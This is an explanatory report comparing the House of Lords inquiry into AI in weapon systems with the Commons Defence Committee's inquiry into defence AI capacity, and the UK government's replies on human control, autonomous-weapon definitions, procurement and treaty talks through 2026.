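# The Commons Defence Committee's AI inquiry and the Lords report "Proceed with Caution" compared

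## Two committees and how they divided the subject, 2022 to 2024

Two committees of the UK Parliament have examined how the armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI), and both addressed their recommendations mainly to the Ministry of Defence (MOD). A House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* on 1 December 2023. It covered autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, and the control that people should keep over them. The House of Commons Defence Committee published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* on 10 January 2025. It covered how fast the MOD was adopting AI and whether British industry could supply it. The MPs left out law and ethics because the Lords had already covered them.

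### Powers and follow-up

A select committee is a cross-party group of members of one House that takes evidence on a subject and publishes recommendations. The government normally replies within two months and can reject any of them. A committee's powers are mostly powers to investigate. According to Hansard (2023), Parliament's official record, the motion that set up the Lords committee on 31 January 2023 allowed it to send for people, papers and records, appoint specialist advisers and meet outside Westminster.

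No committee can order the MOD to do anything, so much depends on whether someone later asks ministers what they have done. The Defence Committee is well placed to do this because the Commons gives it a standing remit over the MOD's spending, administration and policy, and it can reopen a subject when it likes. However, all Commons select committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves for a general election, and the next House then appoints new ones.

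The Lords committee was a special inquiry committee, which the House creates for one subject and a fixed term, and which ends when it publishes its report. The Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's committee work, is then responsible for any follow-up, according to the House of Lords' *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2023/24?* (2024). In 2019, the Liaison Committee recommended that a former chair should be able to ask it for a small number of further evidence sessions (Hansard, *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)*, 2019).

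Follow-up of this kind has had some effect before. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022) reports that an earlier Lords committee on AI urged the government in 2018 to align its definition of autonomous weapons with other countries'. The government declined, and the Liaison Committee repeated the request. The government later adopted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "automated" systems, which was less than the committee had wanted.

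The 2023 committee's report has had less follow-up. Lord Mitchell, one of the committee's Labour members, said in the Lords debate of 19 April 2024 that he had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date and that the government had ignored the request (Hansard, 2024). The House's review of 2023/24 and its successor, *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2024/25?* (House of Lords, 2025), mention follow-up letters on bribery law, youth unemployment, adult social care and several other past inquiries, but none on AI in weapons.

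### The policy both committees started from

In June 2022 the MOD published two documents side by side. The first, the Defence AI Strategy, set four objectives:

- make defence an "AI ready" organisation;
- adopt and exploit AI at pace and scale;
- strengthen the UK's defence and security AI "ecosystem", meaning the companies, universities and laboratories that develop the technology;
- shape AI's development worldwide in favour of security, stability and democratic values.

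The MOD intended to use AI in everything from office work to combat, including weapons. The House of Lords Liaison Committee noted that the ministry already had more than 200 AI-related research and development programmes.

The companion policy statement, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", set out five ethical principles. "Human-centricity" means weighing a system's good and bad effects on people over its whole life. Under "responsibility", identifiable people must answer for what a system does and have defined means of controlling it. "Understanding" requires people who work with a system to understand it and its outputs well enough for their role. "Bias and harm mitigation" requires those in charge to look for and reduce unintended harms, and "reliability" covers robustness, security and consistent performance.

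The statement also set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel and required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any AI weapon that identifies and attacks targets. The type and timing of human control would therefore vary with the weapon, the threat and the setting. The MOD repeated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign and others objected that the MOD had not explained how it would decide what involvement a given context needed.

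The MOD had presented ambition and restraint as a single policy, but Parliament mostly examined them separately. The Lords concentrated on the principles and on what human involvement means for a weapon. The Commons inquiry set out to test the third objective, strengthening the AI ecosystem, according to its launch notice, UK Parliament's *Defence Committee launch Sub-Committee on AI in Defence* (2023).

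### One inquiry after the other

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed the Lords inquiry in 2022. The Liaison Committee received 20 proposals that year and recommended four. It looked for subjects that complemented the work of Commons departmental committees and that a committee could finish within a year. It saw little scope for overlap with the Defence Committee's future programme and said a new committee would typically consult others where overlap arose.

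Lord Lisvane, who sits without party affiliation and was once the most senior official of the House of Commons, chaired the Lords committee. Its members included a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, and a former head of the armed forces, Lord Houghton. The House gave the committee until 30 November 2023 to report, and the report appeared the next day. In the April 2024 debate, Baroness Hodgson, another member, said the committee had confined itself to lethal systems because its time was limited. Lord Houghton pointed out that a study of weapons was bound to concentrate on open warfare, although members were conscious of AI-driven disinformation and other hostile acts below that threshold.

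The Commons inquiry opened on 14 December 2023, thirteen days after the Lords reported. The Defence Committee gave the work to a sub-committee under Emma Lewell-Buck, a Labour MP. Its terms of reference consisted of five questions:

- how clearly the MOD had set out its priorities for AI capacity and expertise, and whether it could deliver them;
- what strengths UK industry had in AI for defence;
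- how the government could develop capacity and expertise in that industry;
- how it could help AI companies into defence supply chains at home and abroad;
- how it could champion the UK sector within Pillar 2 of AUKUS, the advanced-technology strand of the partnership with Australia and the United States.

None of the five mentioned weapons, law or human control.

The sub-committee held three hearings in February and March 2024. Parliament dissolved on 30 May, before the members could report, and the July election brought in a Labour government. The new Defence Committee, chaired by Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, decided to complete the inquiry using the evidence its predecessor had gathered. Lewell-Buck and Derek Twigg served on both committees. The new committee agreed the report on 17 December 2024.

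As a result, the oral evidence was about ten months old at publication, and the departmental part of it came from a government that had since lost office. The members added newer material, notably on Ukraine's use of AI in drones. But the only minister they had questioned, James Cartlidge, was on the opposition front bench by the time Lewell-Buck presented the report to the Commons on 13 January 2025. In her statement, recorded in Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025), she acknowledged that the main policy documents dated from the previous government and said the new one had not indicated any major departures from them.

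### The decision not to duplicate

The House of Commons Defence Committee chose not to repeat the Lords' work on the safe, reliable and accountable use of AI in defence. In the summary and third paragraph of its report, it explained that this use raised important questions, particularly where AI would deliver lethal force, but that the Lords had already considered them in great detail. The sub-committee had therefore agreed not to cover them and had invited no evidence on them, and the new committee kept to that decision.

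This was a reasonable way to use limited time, but only the Commons committee left a subject to the other. The Lords also covered industry and purchasing. Their report has a section on procurement, innovation and talent, and Lord Lisvane listed procurement reform among its four priorities when he opened the April 2024 debate. The two inquiries therefore overlap on procurement but hardly at all on ethics.

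Neither committee focused on safety and accountability for defence AI outside weapon systems. The Lords' remit was AI in weapon systems, and the Commons sub-committee set aside safety and accountability for defence AI of every kind. The MOD's examples of military AI include managing careers, resupplying troops and analysing radio signals. Such systems can also fail, and somebody has to answer for them when they do, but these questions were at most marginal to the Lords' inquiry.

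MPs questioned the division as soon as Lewell-Buck finished speaking. Richard Foord, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether anyone would bring the two reports together. She replied that the committee had taken note of the Lords' work, and that it urged progress on the understanding that a strong ethical framework and a "human in the loop" would always accompany it. She did not commit the committee to any joint work, and the Lords committee had ceased to exist more than a year earlier. Cartlidge also urged the MPs not to ignore the ethical questions, but his aim was to keep new definitions of autonomy from restricting the armed forces. When Helen Maguire, another Liberal Democrat, asked when the government would build the Lords' concerns into policy, Lewell-Buck answered that this was outside the scope of the report and a matter for ministers.

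### Who gave evidence

The Lords heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that also submitted evidence. Drone Wars UK's *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023) reports that the hearings began with three specialists in international law, including Noam Lubell of the University of Essex and Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross. UK Parliament's *Lords Committee takes evidence on the responsible development of AI weapon systems* (2023) announced a June 2023 session with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the strategic studies lecturer James Johnson and a UN disarmament official, Christopher King. Other witnesses included software engineers and academics who study the ethics of armed force. Members also visited the military's joint headquarters at Northwood, and the University of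 Strathclyde, where young researchers presented their redesign of an autonomous weapon.

The Commons inquiry was much smaller, with 22 written submissions and 11 oral witnesses. At its first hearing, the committee heard from James Black of the research institute RAND Europe, Simona Soare of Lancaster University and Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal at the think tank Policy Exchange. At the second, it heard from five company representatives, from the established arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin and Leonardo and the newer technology firms Anduril, Faculty AI and Palantir. At the third, it heard from the MOD's Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the senior civil servant Paul Lincoln and Cartlidge, then minister for defence procurement.

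Four of the 11 people whom the MPs questioned had given evidence to the Lords within the previous year. Black appeared on 20 April 2023, alongside a different Palantir representative and Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London (House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Payne then became specialist adviser to the Commons inquiry. The three MOD witnesses appeared before the Lords together on 7 September 2023.

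The choice of witnesses explains part of what is in each report. The committee that heard from the Red Cross and the UN gathered material on treaties, and the one that heard from five suppliers gathered material on contracts. The choice explains less well why the conclusions differ, since each committee had settled its subject before it called any witnesses. The MOD evidence is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. The same minister, official and general appeared before both committees, but the reports dealt with different problems because the committees had set out to examine different ones.

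The Lords did not simply adopt their witnesses' views either. Lord Houghton, who declared advisory roles with three companies interested in defence AI, complained in the April 2024 debate of negativity among the experts, some of whom he called "technical doom-mongers". Lord Hamilton, a former defence minister, could not see why the committee had heard from so many Stop Killer Robots campaigners. Yet both men had backed a report that accepts military AI and asks for conditions on it, and Hamilton said he had been wrong to fear that the committee would turn Luddite. Houghton thought that members had come to see how tightly the armed forces already regulate lethal force, an understanding that military professionals confirmed. Drone Wars UK argued instead that a panel drawn entirely from the political and military establishment was never likely to oppose new weapons based on advanced technology.

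Five of the 11 oral witnesses in the Commons inquiry worked for companies that stood to gain if the MOD bought more AI and bought it more easily, so their criticism of its purchasing deserves somewhat less weight. The Lords heard from a far broader set of witnesses and criticised the same purchasing system, which makes the complaint more credible. However, the two findings are not fully independent, because the inquiries had many people in common.

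## The Lords report on autonomous weapons and the government's reply

The Lords committee accepted that AI could make weapons faster and more accurate and might reduce casualties. Most of its 36 numbered conclusions and recommendations concern the conditions under which the armed forces should use such weapons. The government published its reply, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), on 21 February 2024, according to the legal commentary *Building a smarter smartbomb* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2024). Ministers flatly refused only one demand, for a definition of autonomous weapon systems. On most of the others, they agreed with the aim and described what the MOD was already doing.

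### Defining an autonomous weapon

The committee found that the UK could not easily make meaningful policy on AWS, or take a full part in international talks, without an operational definition. Other states and organisations had adopted flexible definitions that did not depend on a particular technology, and the Lords saw no good reason why the UK could not do the same. They proposed two:

- A "fully" autonomous system, after activation, can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" with no further intervention by an operator.
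- A "partially" autonomous system has "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", for example in identifying, classifying, intercepting or engaging a target.

The government did not intend to adopt any official definition of autonomous weapons "at this time". It argued mainly that people in the international debate tend to treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, and that this threatened British interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It accepted that the committee did not intend its definition to be used this way. It also objected that the proposed wording describes what a system could do, regardless of the controls the armed forces place on it. A ban based on that wording might cover a weapon that never acts autonomously in practice.

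This objection has some merit. One witness told the committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that a definition based on selecting and attacking targets without human intervention would cover air defences on warships, active protection weapons on tanks and even mines. The Lords' definition of full autonomy is similar, so a ban on everything it covers would include weapons that armed forces already rely on. But the Lords wanted to prohibit systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought, rather than every system that meets the definition. A country can define a class of weapon and still permit most of the weapons in it.

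The government also needs a definition for its own purposes, because it often says that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons, and nobody can check this without knowing what the term covers. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, it explained that it meant weapons operating "without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". This is close to a definition, but it depends on whether officials judge the human involvement to be appropriate, while the Lords' version depends on what the machine does.

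The same weapon can therefore be fully autonomous under the Lords' description but not under the government's. In May 2026 Al Carns, as armed forces minister, said that some existing British missiles could fly forward, identify targets and strike them, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Such missiles appear to fit the Lords' description, but under its own description the government can still say that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons. Fear of a ban may justify care in treaty talks, but it is a weak reason for leaving Parliament unsure which weapons the policy covers.

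### Human control

The Lords wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment, and particularly in selecting and attacking targets. They also asked for "meaningful human control" in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon system that the UK deploys, so that it would be clear who was accountable. They did not set a minimum level of control, and acknowledged that the right amount depends on the system's complexity and transparency, the operator's training, and where, when and for how long the system operates.

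Ministers replied that they already had this commitment and met it through context-appropriate human involvement. By "involvement" they meant all the points at which qualified and authorised people, some of them far from the battlefield, use their judgement to direct or limit a system and its effects. Before a weapon is used, people test it, train its operators and write the policies that govern it. During an operation they set its parameters and monitor its performance, and afterwards they investigate what happened.

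As an example, the MOD said that a high-speed air defence system or an engagement at sea might warrant more autonomy than a complex urban environment. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and there are probably few civilians nearby. In a city, a machine could mistake many civilians for fighters, and an attacker often has longer to decide.

The Lords' list of factors would support the same distinction. However, they singled out the choice of target as the decision that most needs a person, and the MOD did not. Under the MOD's approach, decisions about design, testing and operating limits all count as human involvement, so a commander could in principle set the limits in advance and leave the choice of target to the machine. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by the campaign group Drone Wars, overstates the problem when it calls the policy "vague to the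 point of meaninglessness", since the policy does exclude a weapon for which nobody is responsible. But ministers did not set a minimum level of human involvement that a weapon must meet.

How much this matters depends partly on why human control is desirable. In evidence that UK Parliament published, one witness saw it as protection against machine error. The witness could imagine a weapon that always identified its target correctly and struck within the law, but thought human control essential because no such weapon exists today. On this view, the case for control weakens as the technology improves. The committee, in an announcement that Drone Wars' *Proceed with caution* (2023) reproduces, said that control was needed for human moral agency as well as for legal compliance. Making machines more accurate would not address the concern about moral agency.

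The Lords committee and the government agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine. The government said it assigns responsibility through the chain of command, the rules of engagement and named holders of safety duties. In parliamentary evidence, another witness called the government's stance on accountability "an excellent starting point", but pointed out that the discussion had centred on armed conflict and the MOD rather than on other parts of government or the use of weapons outside war.

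The government accepted the Lords' recommendation on training almost in full. Ministers agreed that operators should understand a system well enough to override it, but added that operators would not need a software engineer's knowledge. The MOD was considering a licence for military AI operators, with regular recertification.

By 2026 ministers were re-examining the policy on human involvement, and the Financial Times reported that some officials wanted to make it optional. Carns told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but that the armed forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because their opponents would have no such scruples. He insisted that this was consistent with current policy. He may well be right, because international lawyers told the newspaper that no specific UK commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions.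 One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that doing so could put heavy pressure on the legal rules about responsibility and the protection of civilians. A policy that permits the exception Carns described protects human control over the choice of target much less than the Lords wanted.

### International law and weapons reviews

The Lords had heard significant concerns about whether weapons that use AI in targeting could comply with international humanitarian law. They asked the government to demonstrate that its autonomous weapons would be under enough human control to comply. Ministers "wholly" agreed that British weapons must comply, and Labour ministers have since said the same. In June 2025 Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, told MPs that compliance was "absolutely essential", according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

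The Lords' more specific demand was about the reviews required by Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, in which a state determines whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. In the UK, serving military lawyers at the MOD's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out these reviews, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*. Their assessments inform the instructions for using each weapon.

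Legal review works best for a weapon whose behaviour stays the same. A system that keeps learning after deployment may behave differently a year after lawyers approved it. The Lords therefore asked the government to show Parliament that it had an effective way to review such systems, including thresholds for triggering a new review.

The government answered that reviews are iterative and that a new one would be appropriate if a system update materially changed the weapon. It conceded that learning systems pose particular challenges and that its procedures would have to adapt, but it did not say how much change would require a new review. It also did not explain who would notice if a learning system changed gradually, without an update that engineers could report to the lawyers. In response to the request to satisfy Parliament, it cited the evidence and private briefings it had already given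 the inquiry.

The committee also called for countries to agree quickly on an effective international instrument on lethal AWS, and thought the UK should lead the effort. It wanted countries to agree what makes a system compliant with IHL, with human moral agency at the centre, and to prohibit systems that do not comply.

Ministers replied that international humanitarian law (IHL) already provides an effective framework for any new technology, and that deploying a weapon in breach of it is illegal. They preferred to work through the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They pointed out that in March 2023 the UK had co-sponsored draft articles to prevent weapons that by their nature cannot be used lawfully. In late 2023 the UK also joined the consensus on a new mandate for the group to formulate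 "elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be.

International humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons, but the Lords complained that states do not agree on how it applies, and restating the general rule does not settle that. The government seems to have recognised the problem, because it had proposed that the expert group write an authoritative statement of how IHL applies to these weapons, together with agreed best practice. Its real disagreement with the Lords was over whether states needed new binding rules.

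### Nuclear weapons and other risks

The committee was especially worried about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. It asked the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI there. Ministers made a narrower pledge that, however the UK uses AI in its strategic systems, its nuclear weapons will remain under human political control at all times. They were encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

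This pledge would stop a machine from deciding to launch, but AI could still interpret sensor data or recommend a response, and a prime minister who acted on a false warning would still be in political control. However, the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, took a less absolute view than the recommendation's wording suggests. He told Army Technology that AI-enabled intelligence gathering might feed into political and military decisions. He stressed the risk of escalation if people left the decisions themselves to AI, a risk the government's pledge does address.

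The Lords also warned against a "sole-ownership fallacy", the assumption that only one's own side will have autonomous weapons. They thought the UK was doing too little to protect its systems from attack or to counter an enemy's autonomous weapons, and they feared that non-state groups could build such weapons from commercial drones and widely available software. Ministers agreed that these threats were real and described existing work, such as a Home Office unit that helps the police detect and stop dangerous drones, but they promised little new.

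### The ethics panel, Parliament and the public

The government had told the Lords committee that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee had "not found this yet to be the case". It wanted the MOD to publish the AI Ethics Advisory Panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, as well as an annual transparency report. It also wanted the panel to examine how ethical principles work in armed conflict and to cover AI in autonomous weapon systems.

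Ministers accepted that they had "more to do" and promised to publish the panel's terms of reference, its membership and the minutes of all six meetings so far. They made no firm promise of an annual report. They believed the panel's remit already covered what the Lords wanted, because it extended to all the "principles, policies and frameworks" relevant to ethical AI in defence, but they were still considering how far an independent body could look at sensitive military uses. Advising on a policy is different from examining a particular weapon, and a senior MOD official chaired the panel.

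The committee also wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions about autonomous weapons. It argued that the government needed public confidence and "democratic endorsement" for them, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. It asked for enough parliamentary time and information to scrutinise the policy, and warned ministers not to use secrecy to avoid accountability. Ministers promised to keep working with select committees and to share classified matters through "appropriate mechanisms", but they did not offer Parliament any new powers or regular opportunities to question them.

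In its reply, the government acknowledged that the MOD does not usually consult or poll the general public. It said the MOD gathers outside views mainly through the ethics panel, public events, academics and civil society groups. This gives the MOD expert criticism, but falls far short of the democratic endorsement the Lords had in mind.

### The Lords debate of April 2024

Peers debated the report on 19 April 2024. According to Hansard, Lord Lisvane moved that the House take note of it. This type of motion lets members speak but does not commit the government to anything.

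Some speakers thought the report's title too timid. Lord Houghton, who had helped to write it, pleaded against undue caution. Viscount Waverley argued that "proceed with caution" was "for an ideal world" and that the approach of war made it important to move beyond the abstract and procedural, though he also thought autonomous weapons would require crucial global diplomacy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). Lord Holmes wanted more from the government, saying in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* that it was time to legislate on AI in general, and nowhere more so than for AWS.

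Critics complained that the government's reply only confirmed existing policy, which is mostly fair. Apart from publishing the ethics panel's papers, ministers mainly restated the 2022 policy, promised to examine options, or referred to the internal rules on dependable AI that the MOD was about to issue. They also wrote that the report's overall message "mirrors the MOD's approach". The reply placed no new limit on any weapon, so those who feared too much caution had less cause to complain.

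### The UK and a treaty, 2024 to 2026

The change of government in July 2024 briefly suggested a change of policy. That September the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the UN General Assembly that countries were deploying AI for military use "without agreed rules" and that the UK would lead again. Lord Browne, who had sat on the Lords committee, then asked whether the government supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October the defence minister, Lord Coaker, gave essentially the same answer as the previous government. He described the expert group's work under the CCW, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK commited to global discussion on autonomous weapons*.

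Meanwhile the expert group's Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" of possible elements and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. They included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members but not the UK, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The campaign group, which shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, noted that the UK had helped to lead a statement four months earlier calling the CCW the best place to make progress. It accused the UK of praising the CCW only to stop discussion elsewhere.

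A campaigner made the accusation about motive, and it is hard to prove. But fear of a sweeping ban does not explain the UK's absence very well, because the draft's call for "appropriate human judgement and control" is close to the UK's own language. Article 36 regretted that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

Support for negotiations continued to grow. By the end of the group's last session on 4 September 2026, 76 states had backed negotiations based on the text, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group put the text into a draft report for the CCW's Review Conference in November. The group's mandate was due to expire at the end of the year, so the conference had to decide what would follow it.

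In late October the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee at the conference, proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft protocol by 2028. His plan allowed 15 days of talks in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven countries had wanted a draft a year sooner.

The British government was less specific. On 12 October an MP asked the Foreign Office how the UK was working with other countries to regulate military AI. According to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the minister, Uma Kumaran, replied on 20 October, mentioning a UN resolution the UK had co-sponsored, the international meetings on responsible military AI, and work with NATO. She spoke of building understanding and "practical risk-reduction measures", but did not mention a treaty on autonomous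 weapons.

The conference, which could act only by consensus, compromised on 21 November. Its 128 parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni, expected the talks to establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states could permit but regulate. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down" because it set no clear path to a legally binding instrument.

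As a party to the CCW, the UK is now part of that process. As of December 2026, it has not adopted an official definition of AWS or committed to a binding treaty.

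## The Commons report on speed of adoption and the government's reply

The House of Commons Defence Committee argued that the MOD had acknowledged in speeches and policy papers that AI was important, but had not changed its own way of working. The committee made 21 recommendations, mostly about how the ministry plans, leads and buys.

### From Ukraine to an "AI-native" ministry

The committee's argument begins with the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces use AI to analyse battlefield data for commanders, assess damage, and locate Russian units from intelligence and social media. Some of their drones can find and attack a target after jamming has cut the link to a human pilot. The committee acknowledged that much of Ukraine's AI still had a limited or supporting role, but concluded that AI was giving armies an advantage and that the UK would lose ground to its adversaries if it did not respond.

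The MOD agreed in its own documents that AI would transform warfare, but in the committee's view it still treated AI as "a novelty or a niche interest". The MPs called this difference between words and conduct the "say-do gap".

The committee also thought the ministry had set itself the wrong goal. The 2022 Defence AI Strategy aimed to make defence "AI ready", but the technology changes so quickly that no organisation can finish getting ready for it. The committee preferred "AI-native", by which it meant that people throughout defence would instinctively use AI to solve problems. This is harder to test than readiness. The strategy had given each part of defence five questions to ask itself, on matters such as data, computing power and skills. The committee offered nothing similar for judging whether an organisation was AI-native, although it criticised the strategy for lacking measures of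 success.

The war in Ukraine is good evidence of what AI can do in combat, but weaker evidence of how fast a country at peace should buy it. Later fighting has strengthened the first point. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that the wars in Ukraine and Iran have highlighted AI's advantages, particularly for selecting targets and for some uncrewed systems. They add that much smaller militaries can now hold their own with cheap, precise weapons that use AI.

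Simona Soare of Lancaster University said that the UK invested an estimated twice as much in defence AI as France and Germany, and the committee did not claim that the UK had fallen behind its neighbours. Two engineering consultancies, KBR and Frazer-Nash, valued the British military AI sector at about £285 million in 2023 and expected it to reach £1.2 billion by 2028. The United States and China were far ahead, and the committee thought the UK should specialise in what it did well instead of trying to match their scale.

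### The evidence for a say-do gap

The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasted the number of speeches about AI with the very few AI contracts the MOD had awarded. Keith Dear, a former RAF officer, wrote that suppliers had an incentive to produce "PowerPoint deep" pitches while they waited for funded opportunities. The committee did not publish its own count of contracts, so this part of its case rests on what contributors told it. But the contributors largely agreed that few AI applications had got beyond small trials. The MOD's 200 or more research programmes are consistent with this, since a ministry can run many experiments and field very few of the results.

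The missed target for cloud computing is firmer evidence. Developers need secure shared computing to train and run AI models on classified data. The 2022 strategy promised cloud hosting for data classified as Secret by the end of that year, one of its few commitments with a date. The MOD missed that deadline, and Palantir told the committee that the new target was the end of 2024. Paul Lincoln, the MOD's second permanent secretary, said that a Secret-level cloud on the ministry's own premises had been running since early 2023, but did not explain what it offered AI developers.

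Most contributors thought the strategy had the right priorities but complained that nobody outside the MOD could tell whether it was working. The strategy required every major part of defence to respond within six months, but two and a half years later only the Army had published a full AI strategy. The Navy kept its "roadmap" private, and the MOD did not publish its implementation plan. The committee believed that this vagueness discouraged investors, who could not judge how serious the ministry was. Parts of the strategy were also out of date. The MOD had classed the use of AI in operational planning as "AI future", but according to Palantir, Ukraine had proved it within 18 months of the strategy's publication.

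Secrecy made the gap harder to measure. Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, asked Emma Lewell-Buck, who had chaired the sub-committee, whether the MOD had specialists able to assess proposals for new weapons. She answered that the sub-committee had not got all the information it wanted and that "we still do not have a clear picture" of the ministry's work on AI. The MOD may therefore have been using more AI than the MPs knew. But James Cartlidge, then procurement minister, who had little reason to exaggerate the problem, conceded that the ministry was not yet at the highest level of preparedness. He thought progress was very good but wanted to go "a lot further".

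Responsibility for AI was spread widely. When the MPs asked who was in charge, Cartlidge named the defence secretary, with Lincoln in charge day to day, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. Lincoln then described a policy unit that reported to him, a set of delivery organisations under a lieutenant general, and a chief information officer responsible for digital coherence.

The Defence AI Centre had the clearest task of working with industry. Its head was a one-star officer, three ranks below the Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces. Industry witnesses did not know where the centre was or whether it had premises. The trade association techUK could not tell whether the centre had the authority to make the Army, Navy and RAF follow a common approach. James Black of RAND Europe said the three services sometimes worked separately on similar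 problems.

### Strategy and leadership

The committee wanted the government to address the report's main criticisms when responding to the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), which was still under way. In paragraph 21, it asked for specific actions to make AI a normal part of defence work. In paragraph 29, it asked whether the new government still supported the 2022 strategy, how far the MOD had got with each objective, what the MOD would do next and how it would measure success. The committee also wanted the MOD to compare the British defence AI sector regularly with those of other countries.

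Contributors disagreed about who should lead. KBR and Frazer-Nash proposed a senior named official to coordinate the work. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, thought someone responsible only for AI would preside over conferences and abstract discussion. He wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff to lead, because that officer could make all three services build towards a common vision.

The committee sided with Stringer. It recommended that the Chief of the Defence Staff lead the transformation of the armed forces, with AI as a major part of it. This would give AI a leader with enough rank to settle disputes between the services, but many other duties. The committee also recommended that Strategic Command make sure the services' systems could work together, and that the Defence AI Centre get its own premises and take people on attachment from the services and industry. Lieutenant General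 Tom Copinger-Symes, then deputy commander of Strategic Command, described a balance between "moving quickly on your own and going a long way together".

### Buying AI and scaling it up

The MOD has traditionally bought equipment by writing a detailed specification, negotiating a long contract and waiting years for delivery. Software companies release a basic version of a product, collect data on how it performs and keep improving it. Stringer said that a drone on the battlefield might be effective for only a few weeks before the enemy learned to defeat it, so an armed force that could not update its drones quickly would fall behind.

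In February 2024 the MOD adopted the second method, which it called spiral development, as its default. Under its Integrated Procurement Model, it promised to field a "minimum deployable capability" quickly and improve it in steps. The MOD expected to put the model in place by the end of 2025, but thought the change in culture would take longer. The committee welcomed the model and urged the ministry to carry it out. It also wanted officials to routinely consider whether AI could provide or improve each capability they bought.

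Black explained that buying in this way would mean the MOD kept sending data and feedback to the company that updated the software, rather than taking delivery of a vehicle or missile and largely running it alone. This makes it harder to change supplier. Black suggested open system designs, which let different companies' products work together, as one way to avoid dependence on a single firm.

Soare estimated that small enterprises and start-ups made up 75 to 80 per cent of the AI companies in the sector. These firms needed work or cash quickly, and the MOD often moved too slowly to provide either. The committee asked the ministry to say clearly what kinds of AI it wanted, simplify its competitions and help newcomers form partnerships with established arms manufacturers. It cited as an example Commercial X, an MOD purchasing team that Palantir had found more agile and less averse to risk.

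Contributors thought the MOD was good at paying for prototypes but poor at turning them into equipment that troops use in large numbers. Its Defence and Security Accelerator gave grants to small companies, but very few of them grew to a larger commercial scale. The committee therefore recommended a fund to scale up the most successful prototypes. It named no sum and wanted the money to come from the existing procurement budget. This made the proposal easier for ministers to accept in principle, but the money would have to be taken from other purchases, which the committee did not identify.

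### AUKUS and the single mention of ethics

The committee called the advanced-technology strand of AUKUS a "generational opportunity" for British defence. It recommended that the UK integrate its AI research with that of the United States and Australia, perhaps through multinational research centres, an idea from RAND.

The three AUKUS countries had already held joint trials. In one, which the MOD publicised in May 2023, their uncrewed systems worked together as a swarm. In August 2024 the countries relaxed some of the export controls that had hindered cooperation. Common technical standards would let a company sell one product to all three militaries. However, techUK's members could not identify who in the British government was leading the work on AI, and the committee did not know how the incoming Trump administration would view AUKUS.

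Because the MPs had left ethics to the Lords, only one of the 21 recommendations mentions it. In paragraph 108 they proposed talks with AUKUS and NATO allies on common positions and standards for military AI. Possible topics included "a shared approach to ethical use of autonomous technologies", data labelling and skills. The committee's main concern here was interoperability, since allies that follow very different policies will find it harder to make their systems work together.

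### The argument about risk

Soare told the MPs that people in British defence tried to avoid "regret", meaning purchases that go wrong, and should recognise that excessive caution also leaves the armed forces with less capability. Black agreed that reluctance to try new things could gradually reduce the UK's military advantage, but said defence has good reasons, including safety and political concerns, to be more cautious than the software industry. He thought Ukraine experimented more because Russia's invasion threatened its existence.

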